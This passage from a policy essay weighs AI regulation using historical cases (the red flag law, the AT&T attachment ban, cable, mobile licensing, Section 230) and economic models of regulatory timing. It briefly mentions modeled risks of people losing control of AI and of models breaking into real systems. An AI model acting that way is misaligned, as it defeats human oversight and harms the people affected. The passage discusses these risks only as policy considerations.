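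| Deadline for a decision | None | 30 days after a request for a hearing |
| Expiry | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Review in court | Very limited | Final orders, and provisional ones on constitutional grounds |
| Notice to Congress | Members had to write and ask | Within three days |

A closed list of dangers is the best protection against the agency in Ball's story. If the law names only a few, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, officials have no basis for a letter about homeschooling. The list is weaker against an official who can fit a grievance under one of its headings. Almost any capable model can help with hacking, for example, so an official could cite cyberattacks to justify acting against its developer.

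That official should also have to give reasons and defend them. The four House members asked whether other public models had the same abilities as Fable and whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard. A written explanation would have had to address both questions, and a judge could have rejected it if the answers made no sense.

Courts often have the least power to review the decisions that stretch a law furthest. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual court challenges to agency action, because Congress expected those decisions to involve foreign policy. When the Commerce Department used the Act to withdraw a product that Americans were using, the exemption still applied. A challenger could argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but not simply that the decision was unreasonable.

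Deadlines matter because an agency can block something by delaying its decision. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship law partly because a censor could keep a film out of cinemas while the owner waited for a court. The Bernstein judges applied the same reasoning to encryption. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether a model's parameters count as speech, but would build protections against delay into any licensing system either way.

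Expiry dates force officials to make their case for a power again, though legislators can renew it without much thought. Congress repeatedly extended a section of the Patriot Act that the government had secretly stretched to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, the section's 2015 expiry date gave opponents the leverage to end the bulk collection.

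These limits apply only if a statute contains them. Just Security argued in June that courts would quickly block a mandatory licensing scheme imposed without a statute. They probably would, but a telephone call from the White House is much harder to challenge. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent Supreme Court rulings have left only a narrow path for federal rules on open-weight models. Strict limits on formal rules may even encourage officials to rely on private letters and requests. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that this was already happening.

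*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) compares using old laws for new purposes to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which take more work to fix later. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. Rozenshtein also wants a statute with clear standards and a defined process.

A statute would have to replace the old powers as well as add a new one. If Congress gave Commerce a carefully limited power to suspend models but left the export law as it was, an official who wanted to act quickly could still use the export law, which has fewer limits. Section 8's exclusivity clause would prevent that in cases of imminent catastrophic risk, but it would not have affected the Pentagon's supply-chain label.

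## What regulation did to earlier technologies, from motor vehicles to the internet

Critics of new technology rules often cite a British law of 1865 that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every self-propelled vehicle on the road. Their American examples come mostly from communications, where federal regulators kept outside equipment off the telephone network, held back cable television and took years to license mobile phones. But the same regulators wrote rules that forced the telephone monopoly to accommodate competitors, and the early internet depended on those rules more than its reputation for being unregulated suggests.

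### The red flag law

In the 1860s most self-propelled vehicles on British roads were heavy steam engines that travelled between farms to plough and thresh. They frightened horses and blocked narrow lanes. Parliament set fairly generous speed limits in the *Locomotive Act 1861*, then cut them sharply four years later and added the flag requirement.

| Law | Limit in the country | Limit in towns | Person walking ahead |
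|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 10 mph | 5 mph | None |
| 1865 | 4 mph | 2 mph | At least 60 yards ahead, with a red flag |
| 1878 | 4 mph | 2 mph | At least 20 yards ahead, no flag |
| 1896, vehicles under 3 tons | 14 mph, soon cut to 12 | The same or lower | None |

No British motorist had to follow a red flag under national law, because Parliament dropped it in 1878, years before the first practical petrol car. Montgomery, in *A red flag for one of motoring's most persistent myths*, notes that many people still think the flag lasted until 1896. (Some counties kept it without legal authority, and West Sussex wanted a second flag behind the vehicle.)

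The walking attendant and the 4 mph limit did last until 1896, and courts applied them to cars because the legal definition of a locomotive covered almost anything that moved without a horse. A car was hardly worth buying if it had to stay behind a pedestrian. In January 1896 a Kent policeman saw William Arnold's imported Benz pass his cottage at about 8 mph and went after it. Arnold's fines and costs came to more than £4, according to Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014). By then the finishers in a long French road race averaged about 12 mph, and five years later they averaged 31.

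Historians disagree about how much damage this did. The Independent (2015) quotes a writer who thinks the 1865 law stopped British innovation in powered road transport for more than 25 years. Foreman-Peck, in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, says more cautiously that the restrictions markedly reduced the incentive to invent. The Buchanan Report's *The growth of motor traffic* (1963) puts the delay at only "a few years". Other historians think the law hardly mattered, and blame British firms' attachment to steam and their preference for craftsmanship over mass production.

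A delay of a few years fits the evidence best. Britain had certainly fallen behind by the early 1890s, when, as Nicholson (1982) describes in *The Birth of a Giant, 1862–93*, cars were running in France and Germany in unprecedented numbers. But the car was only about ten years old when Parliament lifted the old restrictions on it. Foreman-Peck counts 334 British makers entering the industry between 1895 and 1904, compared with 322 in France and 94 in Germany. Germany had invented the modern car and had no comparable national law, so its low count suggests that other things mattered too. These are counts of companies, though, and France was still making far more cars per person than America in 1904.

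The longer delay is harder to believe. Passenger steam carriages had largely disappeared from British roads before 1865, and the farm engines Parliament wrote the law for did well under it, with perhaps 8,000 travelling the roads with threshing machines in the 1890s. Parliament's main mistake was leaving a definition in place after a very different vehicle arrived. The 1896 Act corrected this only for light vehicles. In 1916, Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives*, a guide to the rules for drivers, still gave a 4 mph limit for heavy engines.

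### Outside equipment on the telephone network

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran the bulk of the American telephone network and made the telephones. Its tariffs, the terms of service it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), forbade customers from attaching anything the company had not supplied.

The Hush-a-Phone was a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece so that others in the room could not overhear. Its maker complained about AT&T's ban on the device in 1948, and in 1955 the FCC sided with AT&T, which said the cup made callers harder to understand. An appeals court overruled the commission in 1956. The judges saw no sense in letting a customer cup a hand around the mouthpiece but forbidding a device that did the same thing.

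AT&T stopped banning cups but kept banning most other devices. The Carterfone, which Thomas Carter sold to ranchers and oil companies, had a cradle that held an ordinary telephone handset and passed the sound to and from a two-way radio. In 1968 the FCC ruled that AT&T could not ban a harmless device and struck down the tariff. The company then made customers rent a protective box from it to connect anyone else's equipment, which made competing products more expensive.

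In 1975 the FCC replaced the box with a registration scheme. A manufacturer had to show that its product met technical limits, such as those on voltage, and customers could then plug it in themselves. The market soon filled with cheap telephones, answering machines and modems.

The attachment ban is a much better example of capture than of officials inventing a burden, because a monopoly wrote it and the regulator protected it. The solution also required approval before sale, but the test was narrow and measurable, and any competent manufacturer could pass it. AT&T's safety argument had some merit. A National Academy of Sciences panel agreed in 1970 that faulty equipment could injure workers or disrupt service, but it thought a certification programme could handle the danger, so the ban had gone much further than necessary.

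### Cable television

Cable television began in the late 1940s in towns with poor reception, where companies put up tall antennas and ran wires to homes. Broadcasters didn't mind until cable companies began bringing in stations from other cities, which could take viewers from the local ones. In 1966 the FCC required a hearing before a cable company could import distant stations into any of the hundred largest markets. This largely kept cable out of the big cities for several years.

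The FCC worried that local stations, which served people who couldn't afford cable, would lose advertising and stop producing news. Later rules limited the films and sports that pay channels could show. An appeals court struck down those limits in 1977 because the FCC had too little evidence of the harm they were meant to prevent. The commission's economic study then found that distant stations did little damage to local ones, and in 1980 the commission dropped most of the remaining rules on importing distant stations' signals.

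About a fifth of American homes with television had cable in 1980, and more than half did by 1990. Deregulation by the FCC helped, but so did satellites, which had made it cheap to send a channel such as HBO to every cable system in the country.

Lighter rules did not produce much competition among cable companies either. Removing the import rules exposed broadcasters to competition from cable, but most towns had only one cable company, and a 1984 law ended most local control over its prices. A government survey found that the price of the most popular basic service rose by about 60% between late 1986 and spring 1991, although subscribers also got more channels. Congress brought back price limits in 1992.

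### The wait for mobile phones

*Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) gives the best-known estimate of the cost of regulatory delay. Cellular technology was ready in the early 1970s, but American service began only in late 1983. The FCC could not decide whether to license AT&T alone, only its rivals, or both. After it chose to allow two operators in each city, hearings over which applicants deserved the second licence caused further delay, until it switched to lotteries in smaller markets.

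Hausman wanted to know how much better off people would have been with the service during those years. Economists call this consumer surplus, meaning the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. His method went roughly like this:

1. Collect prices and subscriber numbers for the 30 largest metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993. An average user paid about $55 a month in Buffalo and $125 in New York.
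2. Estimate how demand responds to price. A 1% price increase reduced the number of subscribers by about 0.51%, after allowing for income, population and commuting time.
3. Use that response to estimate how much customers valued the service above its price.
4. Assume that an earlier start would have produced a mature market by 1983, with higher prices because electronics cost more then.

The third step requires a guess, because nobody has seen what people would do at very high prices. If demand follows a straight line, the surplus is

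½(p* − p)q = pq/2ε,

where p is the price, q the number of subscribers, p* the price at which nobody would subscribe, and ε the response to price. Americans spent about $24 billion a year on the service, so dividing by 2 × 0.51 gives a surplus of roughly $24 billion a year. With a curved demand line, Hausman got about $50 billion. His estimates of the loss in 1983 ranged from $16.7 billion to $49.8 billion in 1994 dollars, depending on prices and demand, and he put the total cost of the delay at close to $100 billion.

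Two economists published replies alongside the estimate. Ariel Pakes did not much trust the statistical model but found the lower figures believable, since the most eager business customers would surely have paid $100 a month. Gregory Rosston, then at the FCC, thought the estimate understated the cost of starting early. Handsets had fallen from $2,600 in 1983 to $250 in 1991, while Hausman assumed that an earlier service would have been only 50% more expensive. Rosston also pointed out that the FCC's decisions of 1974 and 1975 would have given each city a single operator, so faster licensing might have given Americans a monopoly instead of two competitors.

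A comparison with other countries also suggests a shorter delay. Japan started cellular service in 1979 and the Nordic countries in 1981, using technology that Hausman says came from AT&T's own laboratories. The United States was two to four years behind them, whereas Hausman estimates a delay of seven to ten years. He measures the delay from when engineers thought service was possible, a standard that no country met.

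The estimate is therefore probably too high, perhaps by a lot. But even a tenth of it would be $10 billion, and the public gained very little from the FCC's indecision apart from the second operator. Blocking a service is still worse for customers than raising its price, because some would buy it at the higher price and keep part of the benefit.

### Rules that opened markets

AT&T could also have used its control of telephone lines to dominate the computer services that ran over them, by charging rival services more or making them wait for a line. From 1971 the FCC addressed this risk in a series of decisions known as the Computer Inquiries. It required telephone companies to sell data processing through a separate subsidiary, and an earlier antitrust settlement kept AT&T out of the business almost entirely. In 1980 the commission distinguished "basic" services, such as carrying a call,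 which it regulated, from "enhanced" services that processed information, which it did not regulate.

Internet providers benefited from both halves of that rule in the 1990s. They needed no licence, and the telephone company had to sell them lines on the same terms as anyone else. They also avoided the per-minute fees that long-distance companies paid to local networks. Thousands of small providers could therefore buy some modems and telephone lines, and their customers could dial in for hours at the price of a local call.

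The separation requirement also delayed voicemail. In 1981 AT&T asked to offer it from the equipment in its telephone exchanges. The FCC refused because the company could have built a separate system, although AT&T said that this would take three years and cost a great deal more. The court order that broke up AT&T then barred its former local companies from offering voicemail until 1988. The FCC had expected independent companies to serve households and small businesses in the meantime, but none did. Hausman estimates that by 1994 customers valued voicemail at $1.27 billion a year more than they paid for it.

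Rosston suggests the FCC may have used voicemail as a bargaining chip to make telephone companies open their networks. That might have been a good trade, since open networks could be worth more than voicemail, but Hausman complains that "no rational calculation about consumer benefit was ever made."

Congress went further in 1996 and made local telephone companies lease parts of their networks to competitors at prices based on cost. Economides, Seim and Viard (2008), in *Quantifying the benefits of entry into local phone service*, studied household bills in New York between 1999 and 2003 and found that the average customer of a new competitor gained the equivalent of $2.33 a month, or 6.2% of the bill. Hausman's lower estimate of the gain to a mobile subscriber in the mid-1990s was about $48 a month. The methods differ, but a larger gain from mobile service is unsurprising, because it was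 a new kind of service, while the local competitors sold one that households already had.

Hausman, who had testified for the local telephone companies, expected the 1996 rules to discourage investment because a company would have to share its successful services at cost but still bear the whole loss on its failures. Pakes thought he was probably right that investment would fall, but found the analysis seriously incomplete, partly because independent equipment makers did much of the innovating and could still charge what they liked. In 2004 an appeals court rejected key parts of the sharing rules, and the big long-distance companies that had relied on them soon stopped seeking new residential customers.

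### Light rules for the early internet

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996 because two court rulings had made it legally safer for online services to ignore what their users posted than to moderate it. In 1991, a judge found that CompuServe, which did not review what people posted, was not responsible for a libel on its service. Four years later, another judge held that Prodigy could be responsible for libel by its users because it tried to remove offensive posts.

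Under Section 230, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of somebody else's content. The law also protects services that remove material in good faith. The person who wrote a libel can still be sued, and the protection does not cover federal crimes or copyright.

The protection matters because of the number of posts a forum can receive. If a forum receives a million posts a day and one in 100,000 is defamatory, it faces ten possible lawsuits a day. Checking every post at five cents apiece would cost about $18 million a year, which a large company could afford but most new ones could not.

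In July 1997 the Clinton administration set out a wider policy in its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. The Framework said that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade. Where governments had to act, they should provide a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple" legal environment. The Framework opposed new taxes on internet commerce and asked companies to protect privacy through self-regulation. The administration did not apply this approach everywhere, and it still restricted exports of strong encryption.

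### Did light rules make the internet grow?

Supporters point out that most of the world's largest internet companies grew up in the United States. In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), the law professor Anupam Chander argues that American law on speech, copyright and privacy let companies try things that would have been too risky in Europe or Asia. Review sites and social networks depend heavily on users' posts, and a startup probably could not have hosted them if it had been liable for each one.

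But America also had a huge single-language market, far more venture capital, and government-funded networks that universities had been building on for decades. The legal difference was also smaller than the popular story suggests. From 2000, European law protected websites from liability for users' posts until they knew a post was illegal. American copyright law worked much the same way, and YouTube became enormous while answering takedown requests. Growth seems to have needed some protection from liability, but perhaps not as much as Section 230 gave.

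The stronger protection hurt people like Kenneth Zeran. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on AOL for tasteless T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Zeran's telephone number. Strangers threatened him for days, and he said AOL was slow to remove the posts and did not stop new ones. A court held in 1997 that Section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the posts. Zeran never found out who had written them, so he had nobody else to sue.

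Self-regulation on privacy also disappointed the officials who had relied on it. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission found that only 20% of a random sample of commercial websites met all four of its basic privacy standards, and a majority of the commissioners asked Congress to legislate. Congress had passed a law protecting young children's data in 1998, but it did not pass a general privacy law.

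The internet also became highly concentrated. In 2024 a federal judge found that Google, which handled about 90% of American searches, had illegally maintained a monopoly. But Section 230 is hard to blame for this, because antitrust law applied to internet companies the whole time. Officials chose not to stop Facebook from buying Instagram in 2012, then sued eight years later and lost in 2025. Stricter liability might even have produced more concentration, because checking posts is largely a fixed cost.

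Congress made the one major cut to Section 230 in 2018, when it removed protection for sites that knowingly assisted sex trafficking. Within days, Craigslist closed its entire personal advertisements section, including parts that had drawn no complaints. Three years later, government auditors found that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once. This is some evidence for the critics of regulation, although it is stronger evidence against vague laws with heavy penalties than against liability in general.

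People who cite the 1990s as a model for AI usually mention Section 230 and the Framework, but less often that the telephone companies whose lines carried the internet had to carry everyone's traffic. When the FCC freed broadband from similar duties in the early 2000s, many small internet providers disappeared, and most homes were left with one or two choices. Some of that loss of competition would have happened anyway, because cable and fibre networks cost much more to build than dial-up services.

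### Which cases people remember

Famous examples are a poor sample of what regulation does. Suppose a government writes 1,000 technology rules, of which 900 do more good than harm and 100 do more harm than good. If a harmful rule has a 20% chance of becoming famous and a useful one has a 1% chance, people will remember 20 harmful rules and nine useful ones, so more than two-thirds of the famous rules will be harmful even though only a tenth of all the rules are.

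Useful rules are less memorable because nobody sees what they prevented. The telephone network kept working after the FCC let customers plug in registered equipment, which could mean that the technical limits protected it or that AT&T had exaggerated the danger. Similarly, nobody counted how many bolting horses were calmed by the flagmen who walked ahead of early road vehicles.

Supporters of regulation also choose cases that suit their argument. Thalidomide and the 737 MAX are famous because people died, while few remember the many products that caused no trouble under light rules.

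Estimates of the cost of delay have a similar problem. Mobile phones and voicemail are on Hausman's list because they became popular with customers. He also mentions Picturephone, a video service that failed. If a regulator had delayed it for ten years, the public would have lost almost nothing and investors would have saved money. The average cost of delaying a new service must therefore be well below the cost of delaying mobile phones, though officials can't know in advance which services will succeed. Even AT&T predicted only about a million American mobile subscribers by 1999, but there were 42 million by the end of 1996.

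Most of these cases also lack a good comparison group. France and Japan suggest what might have happened without the British and American delays, but they differed from Britain and the United States in many other ways. Section 230 applied to the whole United States at once, so there were no unaffected states to compare. Researchers studying Europe's data protection law had better data but still struggled to separate its effects from other changes in 2018.

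The 1956 antitrust settlement that kept AT&T out of computing is a rare exception. It also made the company license all its existing patents, most of them for free. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Martin Watzinger and colleagues compared later inventions that built on those patents with inventions that built on similar patents from other companies. Opening the patents led to a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications, but they found no effect within it, where AT&T could still shut competitors out of its network.

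That result deserves more weight than the red flag rule, which Britain had abandoned before it had any cars. It supports the case for rules that limit an incumbent's control, and suggests that those rules need to cover whatever the incumbent uses to exclude others. The finding that blocking a popular new service is very expensive also holds up, although Hausman's $100 billion figure probably doesn't. The evidence on Section 230 is weaker. The law probably helped sites that depend on their users' posts, but nobody has shown that the internet needed an immunity broad enough to cover a company that had been told about the harm.

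## Weighing rules that come too early against rules that come too late

Legislators have no representative sample of earlier technologies to guide them on AI, but they can still work out how much good a rule would have to do to justify its cost.

### A break-even test

Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe in a given year, and D the damage it would do. A rule that prevents a share e of such catastrophes saves p × e × D a year on average. But it also costs a share d of AI's yearly benefits B, because some products arrive late or never, plus compliance costs C. The rule is worth having if

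p × e × D > d × B + C.

Suppose D is $1 trillion, B is $500 billion a year and C is $0.5 billion a year. The figures in the table are invented too.

| | Disclosure rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of catastrophes prevented (e) | 20% | 50% |
| Share of benefits lost (d) | 0.1% | 5% |
| Yearly cost | $1 billion | $25.5 billion |
| Break-even chance of catastrophe (p) | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Break-even if capture halves e | 1% | 10.2% |

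Compliance makes up half the cost of disclosure rules but only 2% of the cost of approval rules. The rest is lost benefits, so disputes about approval rules are mostly about delay.

If disclosure is already in place, moving to approval prevents another 30% of catastrophes and costs another $24.5 billion a year. The move breaks even when the risk of catastrophe is about 8.2%. A legislator who puts the risk at 6% should therefore prefer disclosure to approval, and approval to no rule.

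Lost benefits are easy to overstate, because people can keep using old models while they wait for new ones. If new models add $200 billion a year to AI's benefits, releasing every new model 30 days late costs about $16 billion a year, or just over 3% of B.

The size of the catastrophe matters even more. US agencies value a life at about $10 million (Jones, 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*), so $1 trillion corresponds to 100,000 deaths. If the catastrophe killed everyone in the United States, D would be about $3,400 trillion, and the approval rule would break even at a yearly risk of one in 67,000. Almost any rule that did some good would then pass, even a badly designed one, so the test would no longer help in choosing between rules.

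The formula also treats one loss of $1 trillion like a hundred losses of $10 billion, although a country might never recover from the first. It leaves out entrenchment, which could raise prices long after the rule had driven competitors away. It also leaves out abuse of power, and a 2% yearly chance of an abuse that did $200 billion of harm would raise the approval rule's break-even point to 5.9%. Slower AI could leave other dangers in place for longer, for example by delaying a vaccine. If that added $10 billion a year in expected harm, the break-even point would reach 7.9%.

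### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can easily change it but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, for example, and by the time there was strong evidence that it harmed children, refineries and car engines had been designed around it.

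Amodei cites the dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first supported measures that kept options open. Collingridge similarly advised decision-makers to prefer choices that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong.

This advice applies to rules as well as to technologies. Suppose officials think p is equally likely to be 1% or 11%, and will find out which in a year. At 11%, the approval rule gains $29.5 billion a year after costs. At 1%, it loses $20.5 billion. Over ten years, the choices compare as follows:

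- If officials adopt the rule now and can never repeal it, they gain $45 billion on average.
- If they wait a year and adopt it only if the risk is high, they gain about $133 billion.
- If they adopt it now and repeal it should the risk prove low, they gain about $137 billion.

Waiting to regulate is much better than adopting a permanent rule but slightly worse than adopting one that officials can repeal. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how hard rules are to repeal, and it is weaker when a rule has an expiry date.

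The example also shows why a disclosure rule may have value beyond the catastrophes it directly prevents. Knowing the true risk from the start would be worth about $10 billion a year to these officials, so a rule that cost $1 billion a year would pay for itself if it had a one-in-ten chance of revealing that risk at the start.

### When waiting stops paying

The example assumes that the country survives the first year and recovers. If a catastrophe would be permanent, a year without protection also puts every later year at risk. Evidence can also come too late to be useful. Officials can still act on what they learn from a near miss, but after a successful biological attack they may learn only that they should have acted earlier.

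AI can also advance faster than legislatures act. Amodei warns that in the several years Congress can take to pass a law, AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so legislators had to add duties for general-purpose models before passing the law in 2024. If a study of today's models takes a year and the resulting law takes two more, the law will apply to models that nobody had built when the study began.

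Legislators can shorten the gap by passing a conditional rule in advance. For example, a law might require outside testing once any model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack unaided. This works only if someone has guessed the right danger, and the first half of Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's dangers are hard to predict early on.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

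Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a formal argument for going slowly. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing one that may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some of the industries that have switched will be unable to switch back, and they will do damage in proportion to the new technology's power. Society learns by waiting, since each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

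In a simplified version, the old technology produces O a year in an industry and the new one produces N. The industry should switch when

N − O > m × h × s × [O/(r − g₀) + (k − 1)N/(r − g₁)].

The left side is the extra output today. On the right, m is the current belief that a disaster is coming, h is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and s is the chance that the industry gets stuck. The term in brackets is the loss from being stuck, where k is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, r is the rate at which society discounts the future, and g₀ and g₁ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

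The last term leads to the paper's oddest result, that a faster-growing technology should sometimes be adopted more slowly. With a discount rate of 4% and growth of 2.6%, each dollar of yearly net damage counts as a loss of about $71. With growth of 3.8%, it counts as $500. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, the average wait is 20 years if it is, and damages are one to five times output. At the slower growth rate, the new technology should take about 40 years to reach every industry, and at the faster rate it should take almost 60.

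Those figures depend heavily on the growth rate being so close to the discount rate. If growth exceeded the discount rate, the model would no longer work, so it can't be used to decide what to do about an AI that made the economy grow by 10% a year. The paradox also disappears in industries where the damage would be smaller than the output. In those industries, faster growth speeds up adoption.

The model describes how industries adopt a technology, so it is a better guide to rules on AI in schools or hospitals than to rules on releasing a frontier model. One policy it supports is letting low-risk industries use AI freely while high-risk ones wait. Firms left to themselves would adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage.

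In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replies that people may learn about harms only by using the technology. Suppose an AI product brings $100 billion of benefits a year but would do $300 billion of damage a year if it proved harmful. If nobody could learn whether it was harmful, society should adopt it only if the chance of harm were below a third. But if a year of full use would reveal the truth, and society could then withdraw the product, adoption would be worthwhile up to a one-half chance of harm, leaving aside discounting.

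Gans's argument comes closer than any other in economics to proving that regulators should let people experiment, but it assumes that a technology can be withdrawn after it is adopted. When adoption is irreversible in his model, caution is justified again, and the best policy may be to adopt a little and watch. He also has in mind harms such as misinformation and job losses, which a society can survive while it learns.

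Some risks of frontier AI can be found by testing a model before release, while others are hard to find until people use it. A laboratory can test in advance whether a model gives useful instructions for making a virus, but it is difficult to test how millions of teenagers will come to depend on a chatbot. The case for checking before release is therefore strongest for the few dangers targeted in the main proposals.

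*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. It shows that a regulator who doesn't know what a company knows can get the best worst-case result by capping how fast the company may scale up and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The company may always go slower. If it does, it has probably learned something worrying, and its caution helps everyone.

This is a good argument for rules that change with the evidence. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator wants what society wants. A captured regulator could set the limit to suit the leading company, and an overreaching one could lower it for a company the president disliked.

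### Growth against extinction

Jones had earlier asked how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify. In the simpler of two models in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes the economy grow by g a year but carries a yearly chance h of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

g/h > v,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States v is about 6. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the ratio is 10, so society should continue. With a risk of 2%, the ratio is 5, and society should stop at once.

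As people get richer, v rises, because extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. With a 1% yearly risk and the standard "log" assumption, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. If extra consumption loses value faster, as many economists assume, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

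Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", so his results are useful mainly for showing how much the acceptable risk depends on the benefits AI is assumed to bring. His second model has a one-time existential risk and allows for longer lives. Under one of the more cautious assumptions, 10% growth justifies a risk of up to 4.9%, and even infinite wealth justifies only 7.1%. But if AI also halved death rates, 10% growth would justify a risk of 29%. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer can therefore accept much more danger than someone who expects it only to make people richer, even if they care equally about survival.

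The model leaves out safety research, which could make it better to wait. Houlden's extension of the model allows for pauses. After an August 2025 correction to the extension's code, pausing was best in some cases.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) object that stagnation is also risky. If dangerous technology already exists, the world is at risk for as long as it stays at that stage of development. At a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, a stage that lasts 100 years carries a total risk of 9.5%, and one that lasts 50 years carries 4.9%. Richer societies also tend to spend more on safety. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

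*AI acceleration*, an article in a pro-innovation newsletter, uses this work to suggest that faster AI may be safer. That goes further than the 2024 paper, whose main result is about speeding up all technology equally and doesn't cover speeding up AI while vaccines and law stay the same. If the danger comes from taking each new step, as it may when a company trains a more powerful model than anyone has built before, taking those steps sooner doesn't lower the total risk. Faster progress can even raise it if safety depends on things that take a fixed amount of time, such as passing laws.

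### What a delay buys

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates what people now alive would lose from such a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence might cure nearly everything that kills them.

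He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. On those figures, launching it raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. When he also assumes that safety research lowers the risk over time, the best delay in his model is usually less than ten years, and often zero.

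The first result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom also counts only people already alive, which leaves out the main reason many philosophers give for fearing extinction. A critic on the forum LessWrong said the paper assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems and would encourage people to favour speed. The reply was that this viewpoint might be one part of a fuller view, and that Bostrom would not defend it as correct on its own. His paper also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

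Delay helps only if someone uses the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among serving customers, building better models and doing safety research. In one scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, developing at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of people losing control of AI. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk without delaying any stage of progress by more than a year. It cannot do both if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

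If safety research is somewhat more productive, a developer can cut the risk to 8% by doing only safety research at first, then catching up on development with its growing supply of computing power. Customers would lose all the value they would have had in the first two years, and 13% of the value over the full five years. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a regulator who promised both safety and a short delay would be guessing.

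Jones's 2025 paper makes a similar point about spending. Across 10 million simulations, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI averaged 8.1% of GDP, even ignoring future generations. But in a third of the simulations the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it.

### Precaution and permissionless innovation

Under the precautionary principle, people should slow down and learn more if an activity could cause irreparable harm. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* gives the example of the open letter of March 2023. In the letter, more than 1,000 researchers and executives asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no pause followed.

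The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is among the best-known critics of the strong version of the precautionary principle, under which nobody may do anything until they have shown it to be safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that this version forbids every option, including precautions, because each carries some risk. A country that closes its nuclear plants, for example, may burn more coal, which also kills people. He argued that people think the principle is a clear guide only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

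But Sunstein kept a narrower version for catastrophes. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he argued that when officials cannot put probabilities on the outcomes and the worst one is terrible, it can make sense to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This is the best argument for precaution about AI, since nobody can measure p and some of the feared losses would be permanent. But it supports precaution less clearly than it seems to, because a precautionary rule has a worst case too. The power to approve models might let a government decide which political views the most capable ones may express.

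Adam Thierer defended the opposite default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thought people should generally be free to try new technologies, and that anyone who wanted to stop them should have to show serious harm. He argued that policies built around worst cases prevent the best cases from happening, and that courts, existing laws and people's ability to adapt can deal with most problems as they appear. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had made a related argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), that societies become safer mainly through trial and error, which gives them the knowledge and wealth to cope with dangers nobody predicted.

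The argument is strong when mistakes are small enough to learn from, as they are with most new products. It also accounts for a bias that the break-even formula misses. Officials who get more blame for disasters than for delays will tend to overestimate p and underestimate d. But the argument is less useful for a catastrophe, after which the company responsible might be bankrupt and nobody would get a second try.

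Thierer allowed exceptions when the potential harm was serious enough, and Sunstein wanted costs to be weighed even when the risk was catastrophic. So their followers can agree on the principle and still disagree about frontier AI.

### The inputs in dispute

Part of that disagreement is about whether society could recover from the first serious mistake. People who expect AI's failures to resemble a bad software update are willing to discover problems through use, while those who expect an epidemic, or a model that nobody can switch off, want to find them before release. The incidents so far give some support to both views, since models did break into real systems but the damage appears to have been limited.

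People also disagree about how an approval rule would work in practice. Supporters tend to picture competent testers and a 30-day review. Critics picture a review that keeps getting longer, testers who used to work for the leading developers, and a minister who uses the process to act on a grudge.

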